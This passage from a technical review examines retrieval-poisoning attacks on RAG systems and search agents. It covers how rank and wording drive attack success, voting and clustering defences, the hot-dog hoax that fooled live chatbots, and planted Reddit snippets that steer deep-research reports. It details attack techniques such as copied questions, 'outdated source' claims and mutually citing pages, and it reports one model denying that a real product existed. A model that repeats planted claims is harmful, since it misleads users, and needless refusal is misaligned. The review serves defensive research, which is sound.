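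The effect can reverse when a defence uses the ranking. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) placed the same adversarial document first, 25th or 50th in the list given to Mistral-7B. Its defence gives more trust to higher-ranked documents, and on one dataset attack success fell from about 22% when the document was first to 1% when it was 50th. For most of the other methods, attack success rose as the document moved down. A defence that trusts rank therefore depends on the quality of the ranking, and this one did worse than RobustRAG and AstuteRAG when the adversarial document came first.

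*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) placed one adversarial document at the start, at the end or at a random position, and found that its defence, which restricts the generator's attention, performed about equally well in all three cases.

These results are consistent with each other if position matters most when the generator receives two plain, conflicting statements. Some top-five lists contain no passage with the correct answer, so the planted passage may have no correct answer to outrank. Moving a planted passage from first place to third would help most when a clean passage with the correct answer takes first place.

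Moving a passage from first to fifth place doesn't change its wording, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the text that the retriever and generator read when they moved CorruptRAG's copied question to the end of the passage.

### Separating rank from wording

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) calls retrieval rank and similarity score early indicators of attack success, and says that a passage ranked too low often has limited impact. This is clearly true of a passage that misses the top-k, because it never reaches the prompt. Among passages that do reach the prompt, the effect of rank is harder to isolate, because most of the evidence compares attacks whose text also differs.

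In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks and reported a strong correlation between how well the planted passages were retrieved, measured by F1, and how often the attack succeeded. Their seven pairs of figures give a correlation of about 0.74. But four of the attacks had F1 scores between 0.97 and 1.00, and their success rates were 87%, 84%, 74% and 49%. The planted passages filled nearly all the places in the prompt in each case, so the 38-point spread must come mostly from the wording. F1 scores this high also mean that the attackers planted about as many passages as the system retrieved, so the result is little evidence of where a lone passage would rank.

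In the *ToxicRAG* retest, PoisonedRAG's passages ranked first more often than CorruptRAG's but succeeded less often. Someone who looked only at those averages could make the opposite mistake and conclude that a lower rank helps.

Comparing questions within a single attack doesn't isolate the effect of rank. If a planted passage ranks first for one question and fourth for another, the second question probably has better clean passages, and those may state the correct answer. A lower success rate at fourth place could then come from the clean passages rather than the planted passage's rank.

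A controlled test would build the prompts directly instead of using retrieval. For each question, it would keep four clean passages in a fixed order and insert the planted passage at each of the five possible positions in turn. It would do this with two versions of the planted passage, a plain assertion and a CorruptRAG-style passage. Comparing the results would separate the effect of rank from the effect of wording, and would show whether a more persuasive passage loses less of its effect when it moves down.

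Each question should have at least one clean passage that states the correct answer, and the generator should resist some of the attacks. If moving the passage changes the outcome on 30% of questions, 20% in one direction and 10% in the other, detecting that 10-point difference 80% of the time takes about 230 questions, so a hundred would be too few. Adding a reranker to the same set-up would show how often it removes the planted passage and how far it moves the planted passages it keeps.

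## RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately and voting

After reranking, the generator still reads planted and clean passages in one prompt, so a planted passage that survives can discredit the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which gives the generator one passage at a time and then combines the answers. A planted passage can then change only the answer generated from it, however persuasive it is.

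### One answer per passage

For each retrieved passage, the generator gets the question, that passage alone, and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant. CorruptRAG's claim that other sources are outdated has no effect on the answers from clean passages, because the generator never reads the poisoned passage together with a clean one.

For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Lalo Schifrin" and "the composer was Schifrin." Xiang and colleagues built two methods for combining free-text answers.

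Keyword aggregation extracts the informative words and phrases from each reply, counts how many replies contain each one, and drops those that appear in too few. The generator then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

Decoding aggregation writes a single answer word by word. At each step, the generator reads each passage separately and gives every possible next word a probability. The system adds up each word's probabilities across the passages and picks the word with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

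### The vote with five passages

In the *Mission: Impossible* example, the planted passage replaced the weakest of five clean passages, leaving four. Suppose the generator answers when a passage names a composer and otherwise replies "I don't know".

| Passages that name a composer | Votes for Schifrin | Votes for Williams | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean, one planted | 2 | 1 | Correct answer wins |
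| One clean, one planted | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| No clean, one planted | 0 | 1 | Target answer wins |
| Five planted | 0 | 5 | Target answer wins |

Voting therefore needs at least two clean passages that contain the answer to outvote a single planted one, and it can't help when planted passages fill the top five.

The vote is close or lost for most of the 50 Natural Questions queries that Zhang and colleagues sampled. GPT-4o-mini judged that most of these queries had fewer than three relevant passages in the clean top five, and only a few had four. If a query has three or more, the correct answer wins, because the planted passage can push out only one of them. If it has two, the correct answer wins unless the planted passage pushes out one of them. If it has one or none, the best result is a tie.

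The result may be better for well-known facts. Generators don't always follow the instruction to abstain, and a model that learned the composer's name in training may give it even when the passage doesn't contain it. This adds correct votes on questions about theme songs, but not on questions about a company's internal records.

RobustRAG doesn't apply a strict majority rule to free-text answers, which matters when a vote is close. By default, keyword aggregation keeps any word that appears in at least μ replies, where

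μ = min(0.2 × n, 3)

and n is the number of replies other than "I don't know". With five passages, n is at most 5 and μ at most 1, so the filter keeps every keyword, including one from a single reply. "Williams" would reach the final prompt even after losing 2 to 1. The prompt lists the keywords alphabetically without their counts, so the generator would have to choose between the two names without knowing which had more support.

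Xiang and colleagues chose these settings for ten passages. Even with ten, the filter keeps a keyword found in just one reply unless at least six passages produce an answer. Raising the factor from 0.2 to 0.4 would remove "Williams" after a 2–1 vote but keep both names after a tie.

Decoding aggregation breaks a tie between passages by confidence. If the clean passage gives "Lalo" a probability of 0.8 and the planted one gives "John" 0.95, the answer begins with "John". With two clean passages at 0.8 each, the probabilities for "Lalo" add up to 1.6, which exceeds 0.95, so the answer begins with "Lalo".

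### Certified accuracy

Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't show how it would do against a better one. Xiang and colleagues therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes. The attacker may put any text in up to k′ of the k retrieved passages, at any position, and may know everything about the system. For N questions q₁ to q_N, the definition is

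certified accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ min over P′ of I[ the answer to qᵢ from P′ is correct ]

Here P′ is any set of retrieved passages that the attacker could produce, and I[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the minimum, a question counts as 0 if even one possible attack text succeeds.

Answering from each passage separately makes it possible to certify a question without testing every text an attacker could write. One passage inserted into a top ten pushes out only the tenth, and the answers from the remaining nine don't depend on what the attacker wrote. In a plain vote, if the correct answer leads the runner-up by at least two votes among those nine, the attacker's one vote can't change the result. With a lead of one, the attacker can force a tie, so the question doesn't count as certified.

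For keyword aggregation, Xiang and colleagues find which keywords one planted passage could push above the threshold. They then run the generator on every combination of these keywords and certify the question only if all the answers are correct.

The main experiment used 100 questions per dataset, each with ten passages from Google Search, one of them corrupted. RealtimeQA contains questions about current news. The table gives accuracy with Llama 2 7B as the generator.

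| System | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, certified | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61% | none | 57% | none |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| RobustRAG, decoding | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

RobustRAG reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. The largest drop on short-answer questions was with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, where decoding aggregation lowered accuracy from 69% to 62%. Keyword aggregation reached 71% accuracy on the same questions, with 38% certified accuracy. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where the system can take a plain vote, certified accuracy was about 70%.

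With a certified accuracy of 31%, an attack may still fail on some of the other 69% of questions. In tests with one PoisonedRAG passage, RobustRAG reduced attack success from 76–80% to 3–15% on RealtimeQA and from 37–38% to 5–12% on Natural Questions. With Mistral-7B and keyword aggregation, it answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under attack, although only 38% had a guarantee. It answered the other 34% correctly under this attack but might fail on them under a different one.

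Certified accuracy rose as the system retrieved more passages, but it rose more slowly beyond ten because lower-ranked passages rarely add much. With ten passages retrieved, it fell to zero when the attacker controlled five.

### TrustRAG: a filter for near-duplicates

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, works best against several planted passages. It builds on the observation that passages written for the same question and false answer tend to resemble one another. The system uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two groups, and treats an unusually tight group as suspicious.

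K-means always produces two groups, even if there is nothing to separate, so the filter could sometimes throw away clean passages. To prevent this, the system checks a suspicious group with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Several planted passages share a lot of wording, so the system removes them. If a planted passage is grouped with a clean one, the two share little wording and the system keeps both.

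A lone planted passage has no near-duplicate, and its embedding usually falls among those of clean passages. Zhou and colleagues designed the filter to let such a passage through to a later stage, which relies on the generator's own knowledge. The generator writes out its own knowledge about the question and compares it with the retrieved passages. It drops conflicting or irrelevant text, then decides whether its own knowledge or the retrieved text is more reliable.

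The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator.

| Planted passages | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, filter only | TrustRAG, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

TrustRAG's filter alone stopped nearly every attack that used two planted passages, but attacks with one passage still succeeded on half the questions. Results on HotpotQA and MS MARCO were similar. Almost all of TrustRAG's protection against a single passage comes from the model's own knowledge. RobustRAG did better than the filter against one passage and far worse against two or more.

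*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also removes tight clusters, but it looks for them in the whole collection. That might catch an attacker who reuses a fixed template, such as CorruptRAG's, for many questions. It would find little if the attacker planted one passage for one question. Dahal and Xiong's detector, which looks for a passage whose retrieval score stands out, is better at catching one planted passage than five.

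### How the one-passage attacks fared

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested RobustRAG and TrustRAG against five one-passage attacks. The table shows attack success averaged over six generators and three datasets, with k = 5.

| Attack | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 53% | 50% | 19% |
| AuthChain | 67% | 44% | 19% |
| Prompt injection | 74% | 64% | 19% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 74% | 61% | 20% |
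| DenialRAG | 76% | 44% | 18% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53% to 76% of the time. Under RobustRAG, they all succeeded 18% to 20% of the time, as one would expect if each planted passage gets one vote. The attacks' success rates differ mostly because some overcome the clean passages in the same prompt better than others, and RobustRAG removes this advantage by answering from each passage separately.

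The remaining successes depended more on the dataset than on the attack. The attack success rate, averaged over all five attacks, was 15% on Natural Questions, 11% on MS MARCO and 30% on HotpotQA.

TrustRAG did much worse in these tests than in its own paper. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, one PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 18% of the time in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 53% of the time in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests. Scoring probably explains much of the gap. Zhurekbay and colleagues count any reply that contains the target answer as a successful attack, and Dahal and Xiong found that TrustRAG's replies often mention a false answer to reject it.

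Voting gave weaker protection in the Monologue paper. Zhao and colleagues ran the attacks against a defence modelled on RobustRAG, with Llama 3.1 8B and k = 5. On Natural Questions, the four older attacks succeeded 25 to 48% of the time, compared with 13 to 18% in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests on the same generator. Prompt injection's success rate dropped the most, from 48% to 12% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell only from 34% to 25% on Natural Questions and rose from 14% to 18% on MS MARCO.

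The choice of questions may explain why these rates are higher, but scoring can't, because Zhao and colleagues used the stricter method. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, and those are more likely to have clean passages that state the answer. Zhao and colleagues counted all 100 targets in each dataset. When no clean passage stated the answer, the planted passage may have cast the only vote. The two implementations may also count answers differently.

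### Weighting the votes

A majority vote gives an anonymous web page the same weight as an official record. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) generates an answer for each source and weights its vote by an estimate of the source's reliability. For example, if an official record has a weight of 0.9 and an unknown website has 0.3, the record's answer wins what would otherwise be a 1–1 tie. Weights don't help if the attacker has edited a trusted source, because the false passage then gets that source's weight.

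*ReliabilityRAG* treats a higher search rank as a sign of reliability. The generator answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives that set to the generator. It breaks ties in favor of the set with higher-ranked passages.

Suppose one clean passage says Schifrin, the planted passage says Williams, and the other three give no answer. If the contradiction check treats "I don't know" as compatible with both names, each name belongs to a consistent set of four passages. The ranking breaks the tie, and a planted passage that copies the question usually ranks first. The system would then discard the only passage with the correct answer. If two clean passages name Schifrin, their set has four passages and the planted passage's set has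 three, so the correct answer wins, as it does in the plain vote.

*ReliabilityRAG* assumes that an attacker will find it hard to reach the top ranks, because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. That assumption is more reasonable for web search than for a company's document collection, where copying the question into a passage is usually enough to rank highly. The paper also proves that, if at most a fifth of the passages are malicious, the chance of selecting one shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved passages grows. One planted passage in five meets that limit, but the proof applies only when many passages are retrieved. It also assumes that the contradiction check will usually notice a conflict between a clean answer and a malicious one, but a clean passage that gives no answer does not conflict with a malicious one.

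*PRA-RAG* (2026), whose test attacks include PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, guarantees a limit on how far planted text can shift the combined representation of the retrieved passages. This is weaker than certified accuracy because a small shift could still change the answer.

### Questions that need several passages

Answering from each passage separately works badly when no passage contains the whole answer. For AuthChain's question about Warren Bryant's drug stores, the generator should reply "I don't know" to each of the two clean passages that together give the answer. AuthChain's planted passage covers every step and could win the vote 1 to 0. This probably explains much of why RobustRAG left twice as many successful attacks on HotpotQA as on Natural Questions.

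Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. Zhou and colleagues included HotpotQA and measured accuracy with no planted passages.

| Generator | Dataset | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | HotpotQA | 57% | 78% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 64% | 82% | 54% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Natural Questions | 70% | 69% | 57% |
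| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 70% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 76% | 76% | 45% |

On HotpotQA, RobustRAG scored 17 to 28 points lower than ordinary RAG, and two of the three generators would have done better with no retrieval. All three scored 54% with RobustRAG. This may be a coincidence, but another table in the paper repeats one defence's results under a different defence and dataset, so a copying error is possible here too.

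Losses also occur on questions that don't require several steps. GPT-4o lost 31 points on Natural Questions, perhaps because reducing replies to keywords discards information it would otherwise use. Xiang and colleagues found almost no loss on the same dataset, but they used older and weaker generators.

RobustRAG is also slower than ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times the usual response time for short answers, while Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times. The two results may differ largely because of whether the system runs the separate calls in parallel. TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

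Putting two or three neighbouring passages in each group lets the generator combine some facts, but it leaves fewer votes. Five passages in pairs make only three groups, and a planted passage can corrupt the answer from the group that contains the best clean passage. With ten passages in groups of three, Xiang and colleagues recovered the seven points that Mistral-7B had lost on RealtimeQA, but certified accuracy was lower.

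The RobustRAG paper suggests splitting a complex question into simpler ones and voting on the answer to each. Every step would then need its own majority, and one false answer could make the final answer wrong. If voting protected each step 80% of the time and the steps were independent, it would protect a two-step question only 64% of the time. But the attacker would also have to get the planted passage retrieved for one of the simpler questions, and a passage written for the original question might not rank high enough.

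## The hot-dog article: one web page against live AI search

Voting among passages can't filter out a planted one when no clean passage answers the question. In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* how he picked a subject that nobody had written about and published one false web page on it. Within a day, Google's and OpenAI's products were repeating its claims.

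### One page and a day's wait

Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. It claims that competitive hot-dog eating is a popular hobby among technology reporters, and ranks them by their results at a made-up 2026 championship in South Dakota. He put himself first, above some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission.

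Less than 24 hours later, Germain asked several chatbots about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. The Gemini app, ChatGPT and AI Overviews (the generated summaries above Google's search results) repeated the ranking from his page, but Anthropic's Claude did not. He concluded that Claude wasn't fooled, but Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* suggests that Claude may only have been slower to pick up the page.

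Some of the replies included a caveat that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added a line to the article saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat the article as more serious. The line offers no evidence, so this looks like another case of a generator relying on a passage's description of itself. But he had no unedited copy of the page for comparison, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time.

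The security writer Bruce Schneier reposted the story under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), which misdescribes the attack. Germain targeted the web searches that chatbots run when they lack an answer. A page that changes replies within a day almost certainly reached the chatbot through search, because companies don't retrain their models that quickly.

### Whether it still worked afterwards

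Google told Germain that the ranking systems behind its AI answers keep results 99% free of spam, and that it was working against attempts to game them. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt covert efforts to influence its tools.

When Gizmodo later asked Google which tech journalists can eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview replied that no prominent tech journalists were known for it. ChatGPT first made up its own list of champions. When Gizmodo pressed it for real information, it attributed the claim to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page and coverage of it.

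Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had responded. They may have, but the web had changed too. Germain's BBC article and the follow-up stories all explained that the championship was fake, so a search now returned several pages contradicting the original. ChatGPT's links suggest it had found some of them.

Germain's other hoax, a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, lasted longer. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host typed the subject into Google, and the AI Overview described two of Germain's invented officers. So at that point Google had neither excluded his website nor found a general way to recognise such pages.

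Google later updated its policies, according to Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian report on Germain's follow-up investigation. Google called the update a clarification and said it had long applied its spam rules to its AI features. The report adds that people were still using the same techniques on Google's search.

### A question with no other source

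Unlike the planted passages in most of the laboratory attacks, Germain's page did not have to compete with a correct answer, either on other pages or in the model's own knowledge. The contest never took place, so no model could have learned who won it, and people seldom publish the true answer, that no such ranking exists, until someone claims otherwise.

His page was also easy to retrieve, because its title was almost the same as the question he asked and no other page competed for the top places. The title served the same purpose as the copied question in PoisonedRAG. Gizmodo found that Google's data on searches for the topic was a flat line. Both the retrieval rate and the conditional success rate in the working formula should be close to their maximum. The nearest laboratory equivalent is the DenialRAG test without clean passages, where the attack usually succeeded.

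Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried the same trick when there were already pages on the subject. She published an article that ranked her first in a supposed later contest in Paris. According to Scientific American, the chatbot still named Germain as champion. He thought the most likely reason was that his BBC article and several blog posts had also repeated his claim, even though the BBC article called it false. If so, the false claim had an advantage because it was published first, and one new page couldn't overcome it. This was a single attempt, so there could be other explanations, such as how highly each site ranked.

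Real questions can leave a similar gap even when many pages mention the subject. Gizmodo lists other examples from Germain, including AI results about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey that came directly from the clinics' press releases. Many pages cover that question, but most of their publishers want to sell something. Germain advises trusting AI search on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because so many sources agree, and distrusting it on product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news.

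### What a search agent changes

The RAG systems in the earlier experiments mostly search once, using the user's question. A search agent is a language model that chooses its own search terms, reads the results and may search again. A deep-research agent repeats this tens or hundreds of times and writes a long report with citations, according to the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

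This makes copying the user's question into a planted passage less effective. Suppose a user asks which antivirus program to buy, and the agent searches for laboratory test results, subscription prices and complaints about refunds. A passage that opens with the user's question matches none of those searches especially well. If the agent opens whole pages, a planted sentence also competes with the rest of the page. This may be part of why CorruptRAG did worse in Korn's tests when the model ran its own searches.

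Repeated searching can also help the attacker, because the planted page has more chances to appear in the results and what the agent reads early affects what it searches for next. Luo and colleagues exploited this by planting a made-up criterion for comparing products, which steered the agent's research towards the attacker's product. Across 3,520 simulated research runs, that product was the top pick in 16 to 28% of reports. Injected commands and ordinary promotional pages had almost no effect with the same budget.

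### A sentence on a page that anyone can edit

An attacker who doesn't know what an agent will search for can look for pages that the agent retrieves regardless of the wording. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked three open deep-research systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same pages kept coming up, and one system, OmniThink, fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

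Their attack, WARP, adds about 13 words recommending an invented product or service to one such page. The researchers tested it without publishing anything, using software that intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added the text to the page's snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each link. All three systems used Google results and GPT-4o-mini. The table compares altering the most frequently retrieved page with altering the top three.

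| System | Pages altered | Altered page retrieved | Invented name in the report | Invented name, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66% | 41% | 62% |
| STORM | 1 | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| STORM | 3 | 88% | 46% | 52% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57% | 22% | 38% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 79% | 33% | 42% |

One altered page got the invented name into 22 to 37% of reports. The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but that range comes from the last column of the results table, which counts only the runs that retrieved the altered page.

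Altering three pages instead of one raised the success rate by 9 to 11 points. Most of the gain with STORM and OmniThink came from retrieving an altered page more often, while the gain with Co-STORM came mainly from what happened after retrieval. Altering every retrieved page from a whole Reddit community helped further only with STORM, where the success rate reached 51%. With OmniThink, the rate fell to 20%, below the result for a single page.

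The success rate after retrieval also varied by subject. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45 to 100% of the reports whose agents had retrieved it, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30%. The researchers suspect that the model was more sceptical about the cryptocurrency. The groups were small, some with about ten questions.

The researchers then gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of planted text at the end. They describe the drop in success as modest, but they compare three altered threads with one altered snippet. With three altered threads, the success rate after retrieval was 53% for Co-STORM, 41% for STORM and 30% for OmniThink, which is 9 to 12 points lower than with three altered snippets. Reading more of the page therefore weakened the attack, and might have weakened it further if the planted text had not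 also been ten times longer.

The attack succeeded less often on a broader set of questions because the agent retrieved the altered text less often. In a separate test, Co-STORM received 460 questions about medical supplements, and the attacker wanted it to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The agent retrieved the altered text for 99 questions and mentioned the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. When the agent retrieved the text, the attack succeeded 46% of the time, not far below Co-STORM's result on the original topics.

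The simulation leaves out moderators, who might delete such a comment before a search engine indexes it. After a draft of the paper circulated, moderators of supplement communities on Reddit reported attacks of this kind and changed their rules. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov also looked at OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products, but only at the sources those products cite. User-written pages made up 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI's, so Gemini's product may be much more exposed to this attack.

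### Invented products in a mock search

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology to see whether an agent would recommend a product that didn't exist. A program answered the agents' searches with stored Google results, replacing one or three of the top entries with planted pages. A judge model counted an attack as successful only if the final answer recommended the invented product. The agent's first search always returned the planted pages, so the success rates measure how often the pages persuaded the model, not how often a search engine would find them.

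Hidden text and misleading snippets almost never worked. The table lists the success rates of three attacks that worked better, for five of the models and averaged over all 13.

| Model | One page posing as an authority | Three pages that seem independent | Three pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 27% | 30% |
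| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 73% | 66% |
| Average of 13 models | 14% | 25% | 37% |

Three pages did better than one in most cases, but the three columns also differ in how the pages are presented. In a further test that varied the number of pages directly, the Gemini 3 Flash agent recommended the product for 39% of questions with one independent-looking page, 55% with two and 77% with three. The rise from one page to three is far larger than chance would produce with 44 questions, although the rise from one to two might not be. Copies of the same page added nothing, and the planted pages' position in the results made no clear difference.

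That seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repetition matters more than the number of sources. But each additional page in the Gemini test added both new text and a new source, so the result doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having more sources.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini seldom searched more than once, and the researchers think GPT models relied on what they already knew. This could explain why a GPT model resisted the planted results here while ChatGPT repeated the hot-dog ranking, since GPT models had some knowledge of antivirus software but none of Germain's contest. The two tests also used different model versions and search systems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

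Suspicion also led to unhelpful answers. In a side experiment, the researchers asked models for add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its skills were real. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. After the researchers planted three pages for an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended that skill every time and supplied the command to install it.

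### From bare claims to apparent proof

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted the same number of pages at each of three levels and varied how convincing the pages were. First-level pages simply assert that an invented brand is good. Second-level pages make the claim within an ordinary-looking buying guide, ranking or review. Third-level pages add ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback. Each level mixes 770 planted pages with the same 72,039 genuine ones. If the researchers divided the planted pages evenly among the 154 brands, each brand had five. The study therefore tests how the quality of false evidence affects agents and can't show what a single page would do.

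Ten models each answered 120 shopping questions at every level. For up to ten rounds, an agent could run searches, which returned only titles, addresses and dates, and then choose pages to open. The researchers recorded whether the agent saw the fake brand, accepted it provisionally, checked it against an independent page, and recommended it in the end.

The agents became worse at recognising false evidence as the pages seemed to corroborate one another more. Agents that searched and opened pages themselves recommended the fake brands less often than models that received all the text at once, but they weren't consistently better at spotting the false evidence. A prompt urging caution made the agents check more but seldom led them to drop a brand they had already accepted.

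### Evidence from the live web

Bi and colleagues also describe a live demonstration on a subject that, unlike the hot-dog contest, already had real products and reviews. In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer report invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. The investigators used many pages, and nobody tested whether one would have been enough.

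Germain's test shows that a single page on an ordinary personal website can supply the answer in several live products. The search engines had to find and rank the page themselves, whereas most of the laboratory studies place the passage directly in the collection. Germain asked repeatedly and had other people ask, but he doesn't report how many replies repeated the claim, so the success rate is unknown. He also chose a question to suit his page, and few other people would have thought to ask it.

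Luo and colleagues found no study among the 34 they reviewed that had tested a poisoning attack on a commercial product from start to finish. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov considered such a test unethical because it would mean publishing false information where real users could find it. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that a man used manipulated AI Overviews to pass as an American football player, in a fraud that cost dozens of women $1.3 million.

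Researchers could measure the effect of the gap in a mock search, without misleading anyone. They could invent a hundred subjects, plant one false page on each, and add zero, one or two pages that contradict it. Testing the same models under all three conditions would show how quickly the false page loses its advantage as contradicting pages are added.
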